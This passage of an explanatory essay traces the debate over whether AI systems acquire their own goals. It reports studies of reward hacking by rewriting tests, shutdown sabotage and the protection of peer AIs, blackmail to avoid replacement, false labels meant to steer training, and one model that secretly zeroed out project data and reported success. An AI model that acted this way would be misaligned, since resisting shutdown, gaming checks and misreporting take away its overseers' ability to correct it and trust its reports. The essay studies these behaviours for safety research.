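Gwern's argument about speed mostly doesn't apply to Scientist AI when it is used as a guardrail. If an agent takes three seconds to decide and the guardrail takes another three, removing the guardrail makes the process only twice as fast, whereas removing the person in the earlier example made it 101 times as fast. But a guardrail supervises agents rather than replacing them. Bengio and colleagues also have an answer to Gwern's argument about learning. They argue that probabilities can be used to design informative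 experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. That would cover the vaccine example, but it is less clear that it would cover skills learned through millions of attempts, as AlphaGo's were.

The problem of what to display is harder to avoid, because a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose depositors will withdraw their money if a trusted forecast gives their bank more than a 50 per cent chance of failing. They stay after a forecast of 5 per cent, making the chance 5 per cent, but rush to withdraw after a forecast of 95 per cent, making it 95 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate once announced, so accuracy alone cannot determine which to announce. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) identifies this choice as a plausible way for hidden goals to emerge, such as a preference for more predictable worlds.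 It proposes that an oracle should report a set of values instead of picking one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. This removes any advantage the AI could gain by steering events, but the answer may be less useful. For example, a forecast that a road will be clear, made on the assumption that nobody reads it, may be wrong once ten thousand drivers have read it.

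Training may also fail to make an AI honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest ones, which match what the system believes. It finds that rewarding true answers in training may still produce an agent that is dishonest in situations unlike its training. The Predictor is not meant to be an agent, so this result doesn't refute LawZero's argument. But developers would still need evidence that its answers remain honest on unfamiliar questions, which may be the ones where people most need its help.

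Tallinn's objection from 2011 also remains. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent. LawZero plans to put any goals in a separate scaffold, with guardrails that limit what it can do. Someone who obtained a copy of the Predictor could write a scaffold without those guardrails.

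## 2019 to 2021: Intelligence described as a map without motives

Bengio and colleagues think developers have to work to build an AI without goals, but other researchers have argued that developers get one by default. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. In their view, people expect intelligent machines to seek power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social dominance and so have more offspring. They argued that natural selection also gave even the simplest organisms an instinct to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

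LeCun and Zador supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador inferred that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The animals are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make a creature want power for its own sake. They are weaker evidence about whether intelligent creatures seek power as a means to something else, because a female orangutan that lives alone may have little to gain from ruling others.

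LeCun and Zador accepted step 3 of the tool view but not step 4. They thought people would almost certainly weaponize AI, and that it could put many people out of work. Even in the worst case, they wrote, the robots would remain under human command, and "we will have only ourselves to blame".

### The debate with Russell

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. A forum user later collected the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot like the one in the coffee calculation, but with a button that switches off the person who might interfere. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the best plan includes pressing it, however small the chance of interference, and this again requires no survival instinct.

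Zador doubted that attacking people would be a robot's best plan. The robot would risk retaliation unless it was all-powerful, and an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could ever switch off. The threat of retaliation makes attacking people a riskier way for the robot to protect its switch, but the robot would still benefit from finding a less risky way.

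LeCun said he understood the argument but that it would matter only if people clever enough to build such a machine were also "unbelievably stupid". He argued that sensible designers would put safeguards into the objective, as carmakers fit brakes, and add more when the machine did something unforeseen. If the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically. They could also build a second machine solely to neutralise it, which LeCun expected to win if it had similar computing resources. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that the second machine might have weapons and a bad objective too.

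Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Russell said that people do it all the time, for example when they build social media systems to maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that connected with billions of people for hours a day.

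LeCun saw correcting a machine's objectives as ordinary repair. He agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He therefore thought objectives had to be easy to change, and that people had to correct them whenever bad effects appeared. People should also be able to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as they raise children. He expected correcting machines to be easier than governing people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He doubted only that anyone would accidentally build a machine that had a bad objective, resisted correction and was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

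Facebook's change shows that such repairs are possible, but they start only after the harm does:

harm before repair = harm per day × days until someone notices and fixes it

Suppose a feed's objective harms one user in 10,000 each day, and the company takes 100 days to notice and change it. With a million users, that causes 10,000 cases of harm. With two billion users, the same mistake, fixed just as quickly, causes 20 million. Bengio argued more generally that as machines and organisations become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm, they can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives, and people have less time to react.

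LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the trained systems then did their task without regard to the objective. That was a fair description in 2019, before companies began selling language models as agents.

His remedy fits badly with step 5, which says the law should leave the algorithm alone, because changing an objective means changing the algorithm. A defender can reply that companies will make such changes themselves, as Facebook did. Russell was less confident, because the company has its own objective, profit.

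### Hawkins's old brain and new brain

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a brain research institution, gave the tool view a basis in neuroscience. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he distinguishes the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet that makes up about three-quarters of the human brain, from the older parts beneath it. The neocortex learns a model of the world. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn such a model. He compares the model to an architect's model of a house, which lets people work out the view from a spot, or the distance from the garage to the swimming pool, before they go there.

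In Hawkins's theory, the neocortex consists of about 150,000 columns of cells. Each column learns its own models, and the columns use something like a vote to agree on what a person is perceiving. All the columns use nearly the same circuit, so Hawkins thinks engineers could copy the circuit's principles without copying the whole brain.

The model corrects itself by making predictions. Someone who picks up a bottle of water expects it to feel cool, and if it feels hot, the surprise shows that the model was wrong. The correction happens whether or not the person is thirsty, which fits Hawkins's claim that learning about the world is separate from wanting things.

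The wants come from the older parts of the brain. Hawkins illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which the old brain complains of hunger and the neocortex reports two places that used to have food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them. But the old brain associates tigers with danger, and it releases chemicals that stop the neocortex from pursuing the plan of crossing the field.

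An artificial neocortex without an old brain would therefore be like a map, which people can use for good or ill but which has no goals of its own. In a review of the book, Calum Chace quotes Hawkins as having "no concerns about unplugging a conscious machine", because it would not care unless someone had given it fears and emotions like ours.

Hawkins doesn't think that useful machines can do without goals. Nobody wants to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. He expects designers to add goals, and safety features too, like the system in his car that brakes when he is about to hit something. He thinks a machine with a harmful goal could become a serious threat only if two improbable things happened:

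- The machine would have to accept its first request and ignore later ones. Since designers have to go out of their way to give a machine motives, Hawkins asks why they would give it those.
- The machine would have to be able to defeat every human effort to stop it. It would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport, or something to blackmail people with, such as nuclear weapons. People already guard against this in each other, for example by requiring more than one person to launch a nuclear missile.

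Limiting what any one machine controls is sensible and would make a global catastrophe less likely. It does less to prevent smaller harms, because a machine that ignores a request to stop can wreck a factory without controlling the world's transport.

### A machine that acts needs a judge

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of Hawkins's theory, including the separation of intelligence from motives. But he replies that a machine could ignore later requests without anyone designing it to, for the same reason the chess robot in the earlier example resisted a change of goal. For example, a robot that wants only to fetch coffee would prefer to switch off its microphone if it saw its owner coming to ask for tea instead.

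Byrnes's main argument is that the obvious remedy, giving the robot better motives, is hard. In Hawkins's account, the neocortex proposes plans and the old brain approves or rejects them. Byrnes calls the machine's equivalent of the old brain the Judge. If the Judge understood the world as well as the neocortex does, it would need motives of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again. He therefore assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program written by people. He allows that it could instead be a trained network, but then someone would have to find examples that taught it the right judgments.

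A simple Judge has to score ideas that it doesn't understand. Suppose a robot building a colony on Mars needs a machine to make oxygen. The machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. As the robot thinks of ways to get some, the Judge has to favour the promising ideas without knowing what a lubricant is.

In Byrnes's solution, the Judge passes scores backwards, from a goal to the means of reaching it. The Judge starts with a high score for the finished colony, though Byrnes doesn't know how anyone would write that part. When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine helping the colony, the Judge records that the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" is probably good too. To use invented figures, if the colony scores 100 and each means scores 90 per cent of what it leads to, the oxygen machine scores 90, the gear 81 and the lubricant about 73. Samuel's checkers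 program used later positions to correct the scores of earlier ones in much the same way.

The robot's goals can now go wrong in two places:

- Outer misalignment is a fault in the Judge's own rule. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and whose Judge scores only the share price. It makes good decisions for a year or two while secretly working out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. Even with a better goal, a simple program can only approximate what people want.
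- Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the scores the Judge has recorded and the scores it would give if it saw the results. If engineers switched to a gear that needs no lubricant, for example, the robot might go on making lubricant because the old score of 73 was still there.

Byrnes cites Hawkins himself as an example of inner misalignment. Hawkins's book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he thinks it should. If a person's learned aims can override the drives that shaped them, a machine's might too.

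Byrnes has a similar worry about safety features. A simple program could block any attempt by the machine to copy itself, but a machine that wanted to copy itself would look for a way around the block, and it would be much cleverer than the program. Byrnes says nobody yet knows what to put in the Judge, though he doesn't say that things are bound to go wrong.

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a design with a similar part, an "intrinsic cost" module that measures a robot's discomfort, including equivalents of pain and hunger. The module could also make the robot curious, or make it enjoy human company and dislike human pain. In 2019, LeCun had wanted objectives that people could update, but he wanted this module to be unchangeable so that the robot could not drift towards bad behaviour.

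Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that some of these drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes hunger and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its power supply. The kinder drives are harder to build, and LeCun's paper gives them only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People rate video from the robot's cameras from 1 to 10 for whether anyone nearby is happy, praising the robot or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers then build it into the module so that it can't change. The robot could then score highly by strapping people to beds and giving them morphine and heroin until they thanked it.

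This may not be what LeCun had in mind, and another method might do better. But the example shows why a design needs more than a list of kind-sounding drives.

### Could a machine have only the map?

If the Judge is the difficult part, one answer is to leave it out and use the neocortex alone as a tool. Byrnes once liked this idea but later doubted that such a machine could be very capable.

A machine that learns only by prediction keeps the ideas that turn out to be accurate. But some predictions are about the machine's own actions, and it can make them true by acting on them. "I will tackle this problem by breaking it into parts" is accurate if the machine then does so, and "I will tackle this problem by guessing" is accurate if it then guesses. The machine can't learn from accuracy which method is better, but it can learn this from a reward for solving the problem. Byrnes thinks a system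 without rewards could give immediate answers, as the language model GPT-3 did, but might not learn when to break up a problem or abandon an approach that isn't working.

He is not certain of this, and Bengio's Scientist AI depends partly on his being wrong. Developers now use reinforcement learning in post-training, which fits his view but shows only that rewards are useful, not that they are necessary.

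Neuroscientists have also objected to the division between old and new brain. Birds and reptiles have a closely related structure called the pallium, so the neocortex is not an entirely new organ. One comparison found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with the same number of neurons. Older parts of the brain, such as the thalamus and the hippocampus, also contribute to thought.

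Byrnes agrees with these objections but thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain into a learning system, which starts with no knowledge and learns throughout life, and areas such as the brainstem that help to steer it. The learning system includes the neocortex and several older parts, among them the striatum. In his account, when a person wants to get out of debt, the neocortex stores the meaning of that thought and the striatum stores its appeal. The map would then include the wants that people acquire, closely connected to what they know.

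Engineers don't have to copy the brain's layout and could try to keep knowledge and motives apart, but today's language models usually don't separate them. Post-training adjusts the same weights that hold what the model learned in pre-training, so developers have no separate old brain to leave out.

### Does selfishness require blind selection?

LeCun and Zador's argument from evolution depends on AI not evolving. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2024) thinks it does evolve. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, he argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour, that it may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that their differences affect how many copies they leave, and that the copies resemble the originals. Competing AI products could meet all three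 conditions.

Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They argue that selection reliably favours selfishness only when no one with foresight decides which individuals reproduce. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, so these systems are domesticated. The systems would become "feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich agree could be gravely dangerous.

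This is a better argument than LeCun and Zador's because it doesn't require AI to be free of selection, but it still doesn't support step 4. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since some people breed vicious dogs and an army could breed lethal machines. They also exclude instrumental convergence from their scope.

In an essay for Human Progress, Maarten Boudry notes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate, and says that designers should give every AI goals that apply only while it is running. But chess engines, like Deep Blue, model only the board. A goal with a time limit would help if training reliably produced it, but whether training can do that is the problem Byrnes raised.

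The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with dogs is too reassuring. They argue that farmers breed animals for traits such as better milk, which don't affect who is in control, while developers breed AI for intelligence, which narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people control it. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control.

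Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that selecting on outward behaviour is "not without risk", but adds that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. However, a dog with a hidden fault can bite a few people before its owner stops breeding from it, while a company may release the same model to millions of users at once.

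Boudry also quotes Eric Drexler's point that machine learning selects parameters and training procedures, not whole systems struggling to survive. This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to have an animal's survival instinct. But training still keeps whatever scores well, which can include traits that nobody wanted.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced such a trait by selection alone. They gave 20 AI agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. In another, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500. When an agent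 went bankrupt, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to make a replacement.

In the first round of the token market, agents wrote 309 tokens on average. An agent that kept this up would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. After 25 rounds, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote less did less working. Surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, so the rewriting itself doesn't explain the fall in accuracy in the token market.

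No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned to save money by answering badly. Boudry could fairly reply that people set the rule and that no agent became selfish. The tasks were also artificial, and a customer who checked the answers would soon have complained. Even so, accuracy collapsed under a rule that charged only for tokens.

People may not always do the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a future in which an AI's traits depend on how well earlier AIs designed and spread their successors. Boudry and Friederich think such machines would choose their successors with foresight rather than blindly. That foresight would protect people only if the machines already had good aims.

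A breeder, a payment rule and a training score all play the role of Byrnes's Judge. Each selects by a standard that may leave out something people want, as the token market left out accuracy. Hawkins may be right that a map has no motives, and Boudry that intelligence doesn't bring selfishness with it, but both could be right even if that standard is a bad one. So step 1 can be true of the map even if step 4 is false of the machine that uses it. The fault in the token market was in the prompts, and a rule about applications could address that more easily than a fault in a model's weights.

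## 2020 to 2026: Language models become agents, and researchers test whether they have aims of their own

A large language model that has only gone through pre-training is close to Hawkins's map. Given a piece of text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Pre-training adjusts the weights to make these predictions accurate on a vast collection of human writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's function as answering one kind of question: if this text came from the public internet, what would probably follow? After "The lorry crossed the", the model might give "bridge" a probability of 0.3 and "border" 0.2, and it would calculate the same probabilities whether or not there was a lorry.

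### From prediction to action

Developers can turn such a model into an agent by adding software around it, in three stages:

1. The software picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces sentences.
2. For a chatbot, the developer puts hidden text before the user's message. It describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample conversation. A helpful reply is now what would probably follow the user's message, so the model tends to produce one.
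3. For an agent, the hidden text also lists commands, such as one for sending an email. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished.

Suppose a delivery firm adds the line "Get parcel 12 to the hospital by noon". The model writes a command to check the traffic, and the scaffold adds the reply that the bridge is closed. In human writing, a competent dispatcher would then send the van another way, so the model writes an order to do that, and the scaffold sends it. The van turns round, although the model has only predicted text.

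A defender of the tool view can accept all of this, because the goal comes from a line the firm wrote, the scaffold lets the model act, and without them the model is only a predictor. Step 2 describes such a system well.

Reinforcement learning makes step 2 harder to defend because it changes the model itself. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out that language models are not optimizers before this training and that developers have to train them to act like optimizers. The reward can come from another AI's ratings, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes.

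Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. In 99 of 100 attempts it tries to write working code, and it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. In the other attempt it rewrites the tests, which always works. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each method by its success rate and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The odds of rewriting the tests therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 each round. They start at 1 to 99, are about even after five rounds, and reach about 96 to 1 after ten.

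Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Nobody in the example asked for it, but the tendency is now in the weights, so any application that uses the model may inherit it.

### Playing a part

Chatbots can produce alarming text without having the aims it suggests. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues explain such remarks as role-play. The training text is full of characters who want to live, including fictional AIs that attack people to protect themselves. When a conversation resembles one of those stories, the chatbot is more likely to produce what such a character would say.

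Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot "thinks of" an object, answers yes or no to each question, and finally names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start. They argue that the model likewise produces lines that fit the conversation so far, without committing to a single character, and that there is no true self behind them.

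This is about as strong a version of step 1 as a defender could want, but Shanahan and colleagues don't go on to step 4. If a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account, its role-play has real effects. Learning that a swindler was only playing a part does little for someone who has already sent him money. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat.

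They also limit the argument mainly to models that have not had reinforcement learning, and say that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down after that training. Post-training makes one character, the company's assistant, much more likely to appear than the rest. If that character has bad habits, they will turn up in many conversations where the user did nothing to prompt them.

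### Asking models what they prefer

Researchers can look for such habits by asking a model to choose between outcomes and checking whether its choices are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question offered two outcomes and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked every question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

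They then looked for scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ uses the bell curve to convert the gap between the scores into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

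The scores predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also showed fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

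Some of the preferences were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model might deny having such preferences. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the scores for saving N people in each country. If two countries have a = 1 but b is 2.3 higher for one of them, saving one person there scores as much as saving ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

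Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose that exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it comes from pre-training, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and the larger models had more similar preferences than the smaller ones. By Miller's definition of a value as a basis for ranking, these models have values that nobody gave them on purpose.

But a model that answers "A" doesn't have to act on that answer, and ranking outcomes is different from planning to bring them about, so evidence about motives has to come from what models do when they can act. Larger models were less favourable to futures in which their preferences changed, but the researchers say this doesn't show that they would resist such a change. Larger models also gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power through physical force.

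### Switching a model off

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of easy maths problems on a computer where they could run commands. Partway through, the models received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown. The later write-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also sabotaged the shutdown in some of those trials.

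Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test in July 2025 to find out why. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they report these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning before the shutdown notice | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
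| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No warning, but the notice comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so even looking at the shutdown file was a failure. With the clearer instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. When Gemini didn't comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress. In a third of its failures in runs without a warning, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle.

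This is good evidence against a survival instinct, since the threat of being wiped made no difference. But it fits Russell's coffee example almost exactly, because Gemini resisted only while it still had answers to submit.

A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is following the logic of instrumental convergence, whether or not clearer instructions can override it. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters. A model that adopts a goal from its instructions seemed to him a "powerful and dangerous tool", while one that carries its own goal from task to task would be a dangerous agent. I think he is right that the first is easier to control.

 

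People can change a prompt more easily than they can retrain a model. But a dangerous tool is still a counterexample to step 4.

Clear instructions also don't always work. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reports that its clearer wording reduced the sabotage but didn't end it, even when the prompt said that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompts. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own. They concluded that the test points to a risk of accidents from unclear instructions more than to misalignment.

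All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In April 2026, researchers at two University of California campuses reported a different kind of resistance, in which models protected other AI systems from shutdown. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that did this. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another system it had worked well with.

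Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) contrasts this with a Google DeepMind study in which scheming almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. The California prompts did not stress it. The researchers suggested in Fortune (2026) that the models may have learned from human writing that people protect those they care about. If so, the role-play view explains the behaviour better than the coffee calculation does.

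### Blackmail and the chimpanzee

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 fictional emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment* that the model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025) reported the results that June in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

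In one variation, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement shared their goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, so conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and some doubted that the new system really shared their goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, and could not say how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive.

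*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace's work with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky seemed promising until he studied the videos and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar.

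Critics argue that researchers studying AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions and a clear theory, and describe their results in language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. The blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The critics also suggest replacing the frightening story with a dull one, in which a model wavers between two desserts because its instructions favour one and its information favours the other, and nobody concludes that it threatens humanity.

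Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray people on stage tells us little about the person. The comparison is a fair warning against reading a character's motives into the model, but it is less reassuring about harm. Actors know when they are performing, while an agent receives text whether the emails are real or staged and has to infer which they are. The researchers don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

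Anthropic's later research supports part of the role-play explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats, without the tools that agents use. In the blackmail test, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what its pre-training text suggested an AI would do. They give two main pieces of evidence:

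- The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- Misconduct fell when they trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the test. Examples of an AI behaving well reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

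The 96 per cent figure no longer applies to recent Claude models. *Teaching Claude why*, by skybrian, quotes Anthropic as saying that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test. But a good score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate of almost zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training.

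If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail came largely from novels and films about murderous computers. Neither the novelists and screenwriters nor Anthropic chose how Claude would behave. This is hard to reconcile with step 3, unless a gap in training counts as a choice.

### A label that depends on its consequences

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, and one of their experiments has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. In that experiment, a model reads a record of another AI refusing an instruction, for example to help maintain a system for spying on citizens, and judges whether that AI complied. The correct label is "non-compliant".

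The researchers kept the records the same and changed one sentence about what would happen to the labels. In the standard version, developers would train future models to avoid the behaviour in records labelled "non-compliant", so a truthful label would discourage such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts. When the sentence said that developers would discourage the behaviour in "compliant" records instead, the rate of false labels fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent.

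A judge that merely misunderstood the question would make about as many mistakes in both versions. Some judges also wrote in their reasoning that a truthful label would teach future models to obey harmful orders. When the researchers let the judges decline to label, the Claude models mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false label 26.7 per cent of the time. A stricter definition of compliance reduced false labels to 6.7 per cent for Mythos Preview.

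Models from other companies gave false labels much less often in the standard version, from 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because the researchers had picked refusals about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to object to mass surveillance. It did not want Claude to protect that objection with false labels, and its published principles for Claude rule out unsanctioned attempts to influence training. In Samuel's terms, Claude's intention to protect the objection is a subsidiary one.

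In another, more contrived scenario, the researchers made each model the main agent on a project to remove from an AI the internal patterns associated with introspection, and gave it a history in which it had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. It hid what it had done in 11 of those runs, once by replacing the project's data with zeros and reporting that the run had succeeded. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes did so openly. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, and the researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini. The result shows that a model from 2026 can behave this way, but it is a poor guide to how often one would.

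### Errors without an aim

In a third scenario, the founder of a failed company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 falsified records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it disobeyed him and warned his investors. Falsifying the records and warning the investors are hard to explain with a single aim.

Hägele and colleagues argue that as AI takes on harder tasks, more of its failures will be inconsistent like this. They divide a model's error on a task into two parts:

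error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams. One model always recommends 14, so its bias² is 16 and its variance is 0. Another recommends 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16. The two models have the same error, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction.

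The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included programming and questions about science and safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones, where they were sometimes less consistent.

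Hägele and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. This weakens the prediction that a capable machine will single-mindedly seek power. It gives little support to step 4, because a patient who receives 14 milligrams is no better off if the next patient receives 6. Averaging several answers reduces the variance, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

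The measure is also a share of the total error, so it can rise while a model improves. A model with a bias² of 4 and a variance of 12 has an error of 16, three-quarters of it from variance. A better model with a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 1.8 has an error of 2, but nine-tenths of it comes from variance.

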